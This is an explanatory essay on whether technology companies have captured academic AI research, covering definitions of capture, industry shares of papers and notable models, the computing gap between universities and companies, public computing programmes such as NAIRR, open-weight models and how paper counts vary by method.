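# Commercial capture of academic AI research: who publishes, who reviews and what gets studied

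## What is meant by the commercial capture of AI research, and how did companies come to lead the field?

Critics who describe artificial intelligence (AI) research as commercially captured mean that the companies selling the technology have gained so much influence over the people who study it that those people can no longer judge it freely. More generally, capture happens when those who should study or judge an industry independently come to serve its interests, whether or not anyone intends it. The AI industry includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies like these build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general AI systems at a given time. They also employ much of the field's talent and pay for part of the work of researchers who stay in universities. Hardly anyone disputes these facts, but people disagree about how much they matter.

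### Who does the research, and how they publish it

A university laboratory usually consists of a professor and a group of doctoral students, who depend on grants and choose their own questions within what funders will pay for. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) use "academic authority" to mean what universities claim to offer, which is knowledge that others can trust because the people who produced and checked it were independent of political and commercial power. This claim to independence has never kept universities from developing products. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's rise, came out of graduate work at Stanford.

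A company laboratory, such as Google DeepMind, is a research group inside a for-profit firm. It builds models and products, but it can also do important scientific work. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the structures of proteins. The main difference from a university is who decides what gets published. A professor can put even awkward findings online the same day, but scientists at technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*.

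The professor's online paper is a preprint, meaning it was posted publicly before or without peer review (assessment by other researchers). Most AI preprints go on a free server called arXiv. Formal publication comes later, and in AI it mostly happens at conferences, whereas other sciences use journals. The main yearly meetings are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, and ACL for research on language. Authors submit a full paper by a fixed deadline. A few other researchers, usually volunteers who have also submitted papers, review it without knowing who wrote it, and the authors reply. The organisers accept or reject the paper within a few months, and young researchers rely on acceptances to build their careers.

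Other people often cite a paper and build on it for half a year before a conference accepts it. Companies can also skip peer review and announce a result in a blog post or technical report, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. A count of conference papers therefore misses any research that companies chose not to submit.

### What counts as capture

The term "capture" comes from the economics of regulation. The economist George Stigler pioneered the idea that an agency created to serve the public can end up advancing the interests of the industry it regulates. In Chicago Booth's *Preventing Economists' Capture*, the economist Luigi Zingales explains that this can happen without bribery because regulators depend on the industry for information, the industry is their most attentive audience, and many of their best future jobs are there.

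Zingales applies the same reasoning to academic economists. A researcher who wants a company's private data has to build a reputation for treating data sources nicely. If the company can also block publication of damaging results, researchers learn to avoid questions that might produce them. The Chicago Booth essay compares the outcome to a coin whose owner lets people report only tails. Readers can work out the number of heads if they know how many times the coin was flipped, but otherwise they will conclude that it always lands on tails. AI researchers are in much the same position, and in one respect a worse one, because the company may own what they study as well as the data about it.

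Scholars disagree about whether capture requires intent. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the standard recent book on regulatory capture, say that regulation must be bent away from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). That seems too strict for research, because a firm that gives grants only to scientists whose approach it already likes may intend only to support good science. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) use "academic capture" much more broadly, for industry's influence over scientific knowledge through funding, sponsorship and partnerships. By that definition, almost any joint project would count as capture. It makes more sense to say that capture has occurred only if researchers end up serving the industry's interests, whether or not the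 industry intended it.

People who argue about capture in AI often run together three claims of very different strength.

The weakest sense of capture is presence, meaning that companies do much of the research. It can be established by counting papers, models and jobs, but the counts need to distinguish company affiliation, where an author lists a firm as employer, from company funding, where a firm supports the work of someone employed elsewhere. Presence alone is not a scandal. Companies and public funders have split the cost of drug research about evenly for decades.

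University researchers depend on companies when they need something only companies can supply, whether models, money, jobs or compute (the processing power that trains and runs models). Establishing dependence requires evidence about whether a group that lost its company support could get the same thing elsewhere, and about what happened to groups that did lose it, because a list of ties between professors and firms doesn't show that the professors lack alternatives.

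The serious accusation is that companies distort research, so that researchers ask different questions or publish different answers than they would have without the companies. Showing this requires a comparison, for example between funded and unfunded studies of the same question, or between what a company found and what it published. Distortion can happen without fraud. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which an industry picks honest scientists whose views already suit it and funds them without interfering in their work, so their careers prosper and their views spread.

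They also give a case from social media research in which the choice of statistical test may have distorted the findings. Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold, p < 0.1, when they measured benefits to users' well-being. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.) Studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election applied a stricter correction for testing many outcomes at once. One of them found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump after people withdrew from the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after it, so the study reported no significant effect. Correcting for many tests is good practice, and nobody cheated. But the same result would have counted as significant under the threshold used for benefits, and readers can't tell that from the conclusions alone.

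Comparisons with other industries, such as the one Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) draw with tobacco in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, can be plausible without proving capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warn that plausible accounts can spread widely without proof. In 1892 a corporate lawyer, Richard Olney, advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come to share the railways' views. Scholars have since quoted the letter as evidence that the railways captured the Commission, but it shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected them to.

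### From two graphics cards to ChatGPT

In the early 2000s, companies did serious AI research, but universities wrote most of the papers and kept most of the people. In 2000, 22% of papers at the leading conferences had a company co-author, and in 2004 about a fifth of new AI PhDs went to companies. Eastwood, in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, says universities and companies split AI research fairly evenly until the early 2000s. That fits these figures only loosely, and any balance was in the standing of their research. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) puts the turning point at 2012, before which the company share of conference papers had barely moved.

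In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a competition in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Their program, AlexNet, put the right answer among its top five guesses about 85% of the time, compared with about 74% for the next best entry. AlexNet was a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that it tunes by working through examples. The idea was decades old, but the team used more examples and more computing than earlier efforts had. AlexNet's success started the race for scale, though its own training took only about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. That amount of computing was trivial by later standards, and a university could easily afford it.

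Companies responded quickly. In 2013 Google bought the small firm the three had set up, and Hinton began to divide the week between Google and Toronto. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that handles long stretches of text well and makes efficient use of large numbers of chips. They presented it at NeurIPS like any other paper, and anyone could use it. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022 and made AI widely discussed within weeks. By then companies were becoming less open about their research. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft, which partly financed ChatGPT, kept the training data and methods to themselves, and that Google did the same with its rival, Bard.

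### Whittaker's argument for dependence

The best-known statement of the dependence claim is Meredith Whittaker's *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), which came out a year before ChatGPT. Whittaker had worked at Google for over a decade, helped to organise the 2018 staff walkouts, and co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The paper argues that old techniques began to work once there was enough data and compute, which a handful of large companies had accumulated through their business. It credits this, rather than the fundamental scientific breakthroughs of the usual story, for the celebrated advances since AlexNet.

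If that is right, universities are at a disadvantage, because prestige goes to the best results and those require large-scale resources that companies control. AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), in a joint submission to a US government task force, describe how this pulled computer science towards resource-intensive methods, until the field treated work that used scarce company computing as "cutting edge" almost by definition. They add that researchers recognised their dependence but seldom admitted it openly, which may well be true but is very hard to check.

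Whittaker extends the point from chips to software and working habits. Companies control the field's tools and programming environments, so "they make the water in which AI research swims", a line that Birhane and colleagues quote. Companies also sponsor doctorates and run joint grant programmes, and some scholars draw a company salary while publishing under a university's name. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, a trade-press summary of the essay, adds company offices on campus and a partnership between Amazon and the US National Science Foundation to define "fairness".

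Whittaker finds a precedent in the Cold War, when the US military was the dominant funder of American science, shaped what scientists learned, and helped punish dissenters. Whittaker sees technology companies sidelining their critics in a similar way, and fears that the public will lose knowledge of AI's harms just when regulators need it.

The claim that there were no real breakthroughs now looks too strong. The transformer was a new idea, and Brookings treats it as a product of basic research. But it came from Google, so it does little to show that universities were driving progress.

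In a blog post also called *The steep cost of capture*, Shah (2025) argues that this is not only a story of old monopolies fooling everyone else, because newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have also assembled the compute, data and talent. Shah concedes that having more companies does not make academics any less reliant on their goodwill. Shah also thinks it was worth the money to find out how much can be achieved with more computing power.

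The Cold War comparison also shows that dependent science can be very good. The same military money paid for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which Chesterman and Loy list among the great achievements of university research. Their essay mainly documents ways companies could exert pressure. Establishing dependence in the strict sense also requires knowing how badly universities lacked alternatives, and figures on that were published two years later.

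### What Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson counted

In March 2023 Nur Ahmed and Neil Thompson of MIT and Muntasir Wahed of Virginia Tech published *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* in *Science*, and most later writing on the subject starts from it. They argued that companies had come to dominate the three inputs modern AI research needs (compute, data and skilled people), and therefore its outputs as well. They measured those outputs as papers, the largest models and records on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models.

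The three researchers also compared the computing power available to companies and universities, using the number of parameters in a model as a stand-in. Among models built for the same image-recognition benchmark, those from companies were on average 29 times bigger in 2021. Figures from Canada's public computing platform suggest that academics lacked computing power, rather than simply preferring small models. Academic demand there for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, had grown 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only 20% of it. These figures are the closest the study comes to direct evidence of dependence.

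There is less evidence on data, mostly the observation that companies collect it as a by-product of having users. WhatsApp users, for example, sent about 100 billion messages a day in 2020. Besides the rise in PhDs going to companies, the study found that companies' hiring of AI professors had grown eightfold since 2006.

Much of the gap is due to money. US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, the same amount that Google's parent company spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, though that total covers AI spending in general, so it can't be compared directly with public research budgets.

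The main trends were these:

| What Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs taking company jobs (North America) | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Company share of the largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmark records held by companies, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

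All of this is history now. The figures stop in 2020 or shortly after, before ChatGPT and the spending that followed it.

Companies came to build almost all of the largest AI models, but universities went on writing most of the papers. In 2020, 62% of papers at the leading conferences had no company author. The other 38% had at least one, so a paper by five professors and one company scientist counts among them. The study found much the same trend under other definitions.

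The 91% figure also needs care. It covers 20 benchmarks and refers to whose model held the top score, counting models that companies built jointly with universities. Eastwood's summary for MIT might suggest that companies wrote 91% of the benchmarks, which is incorrect. The shift towards companies was still real. On sentiment analysis, which means judging the emotional tone of a text, universities held the record 77% of the time until 2017 and never held it on their own after 2020.

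Ahmed and Thompson doubt that AI research will settle into the division of labour roughly seen with drugs, where universities do the basic science and companies do the development. They reason that basic and applied work in AI are often the same work. The transformer, for example, was a scientific advance that went into products almost at once. Whoever leads in applied AI therefore also steers the basic research.

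They worry that nobody outside the companies will be able to audit company models, or build alternatives where the public interest and profit diverge. They do not ask for universities to win back a fixed share of papers, or treat company research as bad in itself. Thompson told Eastwood that it "isn't something to vilify", since it brings cheaper and better products, and PyTorch and TensorFlow, the free software on which much academic AI work runs, came from Meta and Google.

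Others have read more into the study's numbers. The Financial Times reported that the study had quantified "industrial capture", according to an excerpt in beSpacific's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* cites the study and Whittaker's essay for the claim that company laboratories, through their weight at conferences, shape the field in ways that align with industry. But the study measured companies' presence in detail and dependence on them only in part. It did not test whether anyone's findings had changed, and it relied on other researchers' work for the concern that companies narrow the range of questions studied.

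Thompson's own group at MIT takes grants from Microsoft, IBM and Accenture, as well as public and charitable money, according to the disclosure in Brookings. The funding did not prevent a prominent warning about industry's power, but counts of papers and models cannot show whether it affected the wording of that warning.

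## Why can universities not train the leading models, and can public computing close the gap?

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). Universities built one on their own and five jointly with companies, and other organisations built the remaining two. The companies' share is not directly comparable with the 96% that Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found for 2021, because they counted only the largest models.

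The imbalance exists mainly because training a frontier model takes far more computing power than a university has. But the figure also depends on how models are selected for the list.

### What makes a model notable

Stanford's list comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it beat the previous best on a recognised benchmark, drew more than 5,000 citations or gained more than a million monthly users. A model also qualifies if training it cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Epoch's staff can add other models for historical significance or at their discretion.

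Companies can pass most of these tests more easily, because their products bring users and a model can qualify simply by being expensive. Citations should help universities, but a 2025 model has hardly had time to collect 5,000. Epoch's example of a paper that fails every test is "Scaling scaling laws with board games", which used small models to study how performance changes with scale. Universities can afford that kind of work. So universities may have trained many models in a year when the list shows one or none of theirs, but hardly any of those models were expensive, popular or record-breaking.

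Epoch AI's database misses some smaller models. Its staff find models by following the news, benchmarks and the big laboratories' announcements, and a less prominent model can take months to appear. When Epoch projected how many models exceed a given amount of training, it warned that the true number of models well below the frontier could easily be four times higher.

Joint work can also be counted as company work. Epoch labels a model a collaboration only when at least 30% of its authors come from each side, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), which republishes the data. A model by one professor and nine company engineers would not qualify. Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to four notable models in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count of organisations, but the count by sector attributes only one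 model to universities alone.

A better list would therefore show universities building more models, but simple arithmetic shows why these wouldn't be frontier models.

### How long a university would need

Training a model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. An Nvidia H100, for years the standard AI chip, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ of these operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a university department owns 64 modern chips and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Together they perform 2.56 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, or about 8 × 10²³ a year.

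The largest known training run, by Epoch AI's estimate, produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which the department would need about 620 years to perform.

The estimate is rough, because figures marked "confident" in Epoch AI's *AI Models* may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and "speculative" ones by a factor of 30. Even if Grok 4 took only a thirtieth as much computing, the department would still need 20 years. For today's best models, estimates are more likely to be too low, because the leading companies have stopped publishing the relevant details. A LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts one 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If that commentator's guess is right, the department would need about 1,600 years.

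Real academic machines are often much bigger than 64 chips. The University of Utah's computing centre, CHPC, describes a new AI supercomputer with 264 chips. Horizon, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), has 4,000 newer, faster chips, which were running by July 2026 according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026). Britain's Isambard-AI and the European Union's JUPITER are larger public machines. The table compares all of these machines on the Grok 4 job with the largest company data centre in Epoch's records, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

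| Machine | AI chips | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Example department | 64 | 620 years |
| University of Utah | 264 | 150 years |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 | 7 years |
| Horizon, Texas | 4,000 (newer type) | 2 years |
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | about 24,000 | 20 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | equal to 700,000 H100s | 3 weeks |

These times assume that each machine does nothing else. The Horizon figure also assumes that training runs at 40% of the peak speed TACC advertises for AI work. That peak seems to include the speedup from skipping multiplications by zero, which training rarely does, so four years may be a better estimate.

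Epoch estimates that the computing used to train the biggest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the leading training runs would be 25 times larger by the time Horizon finished two years later.

Companies can also do more than a single training run, and they need to, because many trial runs come before the final one. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one site could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than 20 times in a month. A university with computing time for only one run would have to get everything right the first time.

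Universities also cannot afford to train the leading models. *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers* (Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis, 2024) compared training costs with American universities' annual research budgets in all subjects. Training one large model cost about as much as a university near the top 15% spends on all its research in a year, and roughly a hundred times what the median institution spends.

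Universities lack money more than they lack chips to buy or rent, because the frontier laboratories don't have them all. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. But Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold about 71% of the world's AI computing, so a university that rents large amounts of it will probably be paying a company with its own AI interests.

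### What academics do instead

Most questions about AI don't need a frontier run. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with a billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10²¹ operations. The department with 64 chips could do that in under three days, and could train a model eight times larger on the same data in about three weeks. It can therefore build dozens of small models that differ in one respect, which is often the best way to find out what effect that difference has.

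Fine-tuning needs even less computing power. A researcher trains someone else's model a little further, for example on medical records or a neglected language. Fine-tuning a model with eight billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes a single chip a little over three hours, ignoring memory limits.

Other academics work on theory or study the inner workings of trained models. Researchers with modest budgets can also develop better methods. In 2022, a Stanford-led team introduced FlashAttention, a way of organising a transformer's calculations so that less time is wasted moving data, and companies soon adopted it.

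Academics can do a great deal of good research without a frontier model, but they need one to study how frontier models behave, because large models may not behave like small ones. A team that finds a flaw in a billion-parameter model can't assume that a model a thousand times the size has it too. To check, academics usually have to use a company's model, either by downloading it or by paying to send it questions through an interface (an API).

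### How much language research rests on company models

*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) measured how common company models had become in language research just before ChatGPT. The researchers read by hand 100 papers drawn at random from the 829 at EMNLP 2022, one of the field's main conferences. For each paper, they recorded where the authors worked, who had made the models and datasets it used, and who held the earlier records it tried to beat. If a model was derived from an older one, they traced it back to the original. They classed any work with at least one company author as industry.

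Of the 100 papers, 87 used a pre-trained model, meaning one already trained on a large body of text. Companies had made nearly all of these models. The papers cited several types of important work from 2022, and most works of each type had a company author. Only 13.3% of that year's papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, had one. Aitken and colleagues conclude that researchers cite company work at least three times as often as expected.

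The factor of three depends heavily on that baseline. The archive also holds papers from small workshops, and 44% of the EMNLP papers in the survey had a company author. A majority of citations going to company work is much less striking when compared with that 44%. People also cite the work they find most useful, so a high citation rate may only show that companies made good tools.

The all-academic papers and those with a company author used these models at the same rate, 86%. But five of the seven papers that introduced a new pre-trained model had a company author. Academics wrote more papers analysing existing models (11 against 5) and shared their code more often (94% of the time against 75%).

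The academics also claimed about as many benchmark records as the companies. On average, company papers improved on the previous record by more than twice as much in percentage terms, but that advantage disappeared when Aitken and colleagues measured the gains in points. A 10-point gain is a 100% improvement on a score of 10 but only 12.5% on a score of 80, so percentages make progress look larger on tasks where earlier scores were low.

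Aitken and colleagues define reliance as needing something so badly that one couldn't succeed without it. Their survey shows that almost everyone at a leading conference used company models, which is a bit weaker than reliance. It's a reasonable guess that many of the papers would have failed without those models, but nobody tested it. The survey also doesn't prove capture, as Aitken and colleagues say.

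In 2022 many of these models were files that anyone could download, such as Google's BERT. Google couldn't change the copies that universities had downloaded. Researchers who use a model through a company's interface have much less assurance that it will stay the same. This kind of access has become the most common way to release a notable model, accounting for 45 of the 95 in 2025.

### When a company changes or withdraws a model

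Someone who uses a model through an API sends text to the company's computers and gets text back. The company keeps the model and can replace it without changing its name. Suppose one team reports that a model answered 70% of a set of legal questions correctly, and a second team later gets 60%. The second team can't tell whether the first made a mistake or the company changed the model in between.

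In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from about 98% to about 2%, and many people took this as proof that the model had got worse. But every number in the first version of the test was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton tested numbers that weren't, and found that the March model called almost everything prime while the June model called almost everything not prime. Neither could really do the task, so the drop in accuracy reflected a change in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of ability. Narayanan and Kapoor could work this out only because OpenAI still offered both versions.

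Withdrawing a model is worse, because it makes studies that used it impossible to repeat. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a model for writing computer code that about a hundred academic papers had used. After protests it kept Codex available to researchers, but that depended on the company's goodwill, which a doctoral student halfway through a thesis can't count on.

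Researchers can limit the damage by naming the exact dated version they used, saving every answer and running the same test on a model they have downloaded. The saved answers let others check the analysis, but nobody can run new tests on a model that is no longer available.

### Public computing

Governments have responded mainly by offering academics more computing. The chief American effort is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers free access to computing, data and models. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent, according to GovExec (2026). On 1 September the NSF announced a new operations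 centre for it, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center for $35 million over five years.

That works out at $7 million a year, and none of it buys AI chips for researchers. NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), excludes funding to buy or run research computers. The centre will run a website, train users and coordinate the organisations that have the computers.

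*The NAIRR Pilot*, a 2024 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the best estimate of the pilot's capacity. It put the total at roughly the equivalent of 5,000 H100 chips. Most of that capacity was used for other science, so AI projects received about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in all. That was enough to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, once, but it was shared among many projects. It is less than 1% of the computing used to train Grok 4. Summit, the machine that supplied 87.5% of the pilot's capacity, was due to close in October 2024.

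Supply has improved since then. UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI* (2025) describes the university's chips, including Horizon's, as the most AI computing power in academia. In August 2026 the NSF announced a $100 million programme for state and regional computing hubs. The New Carlisle data centre cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price, the hubs could buy the equivalent of 2,000 H100s if they spent all their money on hardware. Matching New Carlisle would take about four years of the NSF's entire budget.

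American public computing won't let universities train frontier models, and nobody running it has promised that it will. It can help the much larger number of researchers who need a few dozen chips for a few weeks, by giving them a real alternative to asking a company for computing time.

But much of what NAIRR hands out comes from companies. The NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners. One of them, the cloud firm Voltage Park, promised a million hours on H100s, according to the NSF, which is about what 114 chips provide in a year. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a guide for staff at the University of California, Riverside, lists credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models among the benefits. Going through a public programme makes researchers less dependent on companies, because they needn't court any one firm, but some dependence remains. Partners'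 technical staff are directly involved in allocating what their companies contribute, according to the NSF's call for bids, and a partner can stop contributing.

Britain and the EU have put more emphasis on owning the hardware. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, and JUPITER both opened fully in 2025, largely with public money. Europe still depends on Nvidia for the chips, but this dependence is much milder because Nvidia can't take back a chip it has sold or decide what runs on it. In 2025 the European Commission also proposed "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. One of these could do the computation used to train Grok 4 in about five months, even if its chips were no faster than an H100. But the Commission wants private companies to help pay for the gigafactories and to use them, so academics would have to compete for time.

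### Models that anyone can download

Academics can download an open-weight model instead of training a large model themselves. This solves the problem of silent changes, because a saved copy will still be the same in ten years. Researchers can also look inside the model and retrain it, which an API seldom allows.

The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and trail the best closed models by some months. Alibaba released 11 notable models in 2025, third behind OpenAI and Google. A university can run even the large open-weight models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Each of the Utah machine's 33 units has eight chips with a combined 1,128 gigabytes, so one unit can just about hold a model of that size.

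But companies usually release the finished model without the code and data used to train it. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it fully open source for only four. When a model solves a difficult problem, researchers without access to its training data can't tell whether the answer was already in that data. Alibaba and DeepSeek also have no obligation to release their next models, so an American or British academic who switches from OpenAI to DeepSeek gets a permanent copy of one model but still depends on a company for its successor.

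Fully open models give researchers more access. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes the data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models along with the finished ones. Marin, a project led from Stanford, also conducts its experiments in public, including those that fail. A researcher can remove one kind of text from such a model's training data, retrain the model and see what changes. This comes closer than any other remedy to restoring the control over the whole experiment that a university laboratory is supposed to have.

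The models are also surprisingly good for their size. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and credits careful selection of the training data. This does not show that the two are equal overall, and Grok 4 dates from mid-2025. Still, the result suggests that academics need not be as far behind as the 620-year calculation implies, since a well-designed small model can match last year's leading models on some benchmarks.

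Even these projects depend on others for chips. Marin has trained its models on Google chips, through a programme that lends them to researchers. In 2025 the NSF and Nvidia together promised Ai2 $152 million, slightly more than half of it from Nvidia. Neither company controls what Ai2 or Marin publishes, and nobody can recall a model once it is released. The dependence is now at the training stage, where a company could stop the next model from being trained but can't interfere with research on models already released.

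### Free accounts from OpenAI

The companies' own remedy is to give researchers free access to their products. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI announces free access to its best public models for 10,000 researchers from the summer of 2026, growing to 100,000 through 2027. Applicants must work at selected universities with high research activity. Each approved researcher may invite up to four collaborators, who count towards the total. OpenAI doesn't train on their data by default. It values its wider support for outside science at more than $250 million through 2027.

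If all of that money went to the 100,000 accounts, each would get $2,500. That would pay for a lot of help with coding, proofs and reading papers, but not for training a large model. The programme offers the use of finished products, without access to their parameters or training data.

This may not matter much to biologists or mathematicians, who want a good tool and can check a proof or repeat a laboratory test without OpenAI's help. Free accounts also save them money, which matters more to those with less funding, but limiting the scheme to research-heavy institutions excludes many of the people who could least afford to pay.

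People who study AI itself are in a different position, because the tool they use is also their subject. OpenAI asks applicants to describe their research and how they intend to use the models. Someone who wants to find out whether ChatGPT misleads its users would have to send that plan to the company that makes it. OpenAI says its strategy is "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention", and it may well keep to that, but the researcher would be relying on it to do so. The researcher would also need OpenAI to renew the account and keep the model available until the study was finished.

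## Who writes the papers, and whose papers are read?

Academics still write most of the papers in the field, and they don't need to train a frontier model to do so. Published estimates of the companies' share range from a few percent to nearly 40%, mostly because researchers count it differently.

### One set of papers, three company shares

Three valid ways of measuring companies' share of research can give very different results. Suppose a conference publishes 100 papers with five authors each, and 30 of the papers have exactly one author from a company. Most studies count a paper as a company paper if any of its authors works for a company, which makes the company share 30%. But companies supply only 30 of the 500 authors, or 6%. The strictest rule counts only papers written entirely by company authors, which makes the share 0%.

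A drawback of the any-author rule is that the share rises as teams grow. If a tenth of all researchers worked for companies and teams formed at random, 27% of three-author papers and 47% of six-author papers would include a company author. Real teams don't form at random, but they have been growing for decades, and this growth probably explains part of the rise from 22% to 38% that Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found between 2000 and 2020.

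The measured share of papers from companies also depends on which venues are counted. Stanford HAI attributes only 11.5% of the world's AI publications in 2024 to companies, far less than studies of the leading conferences find. But 63% of those publications were journal articles, and fewer than a quarter were conference papers. In another broad count, *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023), Färber and Tampakis found a company author on about 5,300 of 77,300 papers, or 7%, as summarised by Zhao, Zhao and Zhang in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026).

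Company authors are just as rare at the Brazilian Conference on Intelligent Systems. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) found that 7.2% of the 1,032 papers presented there from 2015 to 2025 had a company author. The company with the most papers was Itaú Unibanco, a bank, so it would not appear on a list of technology companies.

### What a list of companies misses

Many studies rely on a list of company names, because a program can search thousands of papers for them. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) searched author affiliations in 78,187 language research papers from the ACL Anthology, written between 1965 and 2022, for the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange. The share of papers with a match rose from 1.5% in 1995 to 5% in 2017 and 14% in 2022.

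OpenAI isn't on the list because it has no publicly traded shares. Hugging Face, the platform where many researchers share their models, isn't on it either. The program also worked less well on badly scanned older papers. So 14% is a minimum. The steep rise after 2017 is probably real, though, because the list stayed the same throughout.

A second part of the study gives some idea of how much the program missed. Abdalla and colleagues picked one author at random from each paper at ACL 2022 and looked that person up by hand. About 30% of the authors they could analyse worked for a company, so the share of papers with at least one company author must have been about 30% or more. The program had found 20% at the same conference for 2019 to 2021. Some of the gap may reflect real growth, or authors who had changed jobs before the lookup, but much of it is probably because the program's list covered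 only 100 firms.

Likewise, the program found companies on about a quarter of EMNLP papers from 2019 to 2021, but Aitken and colleagues found them on 44% of a sample of the 2022 papers, which they read by hand, counting any firm.

### Preprints since ChatGPT

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied preprints because conference papers take months to appear. They collected the papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category from 2021 to 2025, when the yearly number grew from 12,520 to 44,832. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort the papers into university, company, joint and unknown, based on the authors' affiliations and email addresses.

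The model classified 93 of 100 hand-checked papers correctly, but with so small a test, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. The unknown papers are a bigger problem. They made up 37% of the total in 2025, mostly because the records lacked usable affiliations.

Maganur and Kejriwal dealt with this by checking 50 unknown papers from each year and sharing out the rest in the same proportions. For 2025 they found 15 joint papers among the 50, and on that basis added nearly 5,000 papers to the joint total. Their counts allow the company share to be worked out in several ways:

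| How to work out the company share | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers by companies alone, out of all papers | 6% | 6% |
| Papers with any company author, out of all papers | 26% | 22% |
| The same, leaving out papers with unknown affiliations | 38% | 35% |
| The same, after sharing out the unknown papers | 36% | 36% |

So a single collection of papers yields almost the whole range of published figures. Leaving out papers with unknown affiliations is common. Stanford HAI does it for its 11.5% figure, and Poleg does it in *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors*, an online chart of the company share since 1990. Poleg warns that revised affiliation records can change even the figures for past years.

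The last row of the table is probably the best estimate, though it is rough. By that estimate, about 64% of papers had no company author in both 2021 and 2025. The number of papers more than tripled after ChatGPT, but the split between universities and companies hardly changed.

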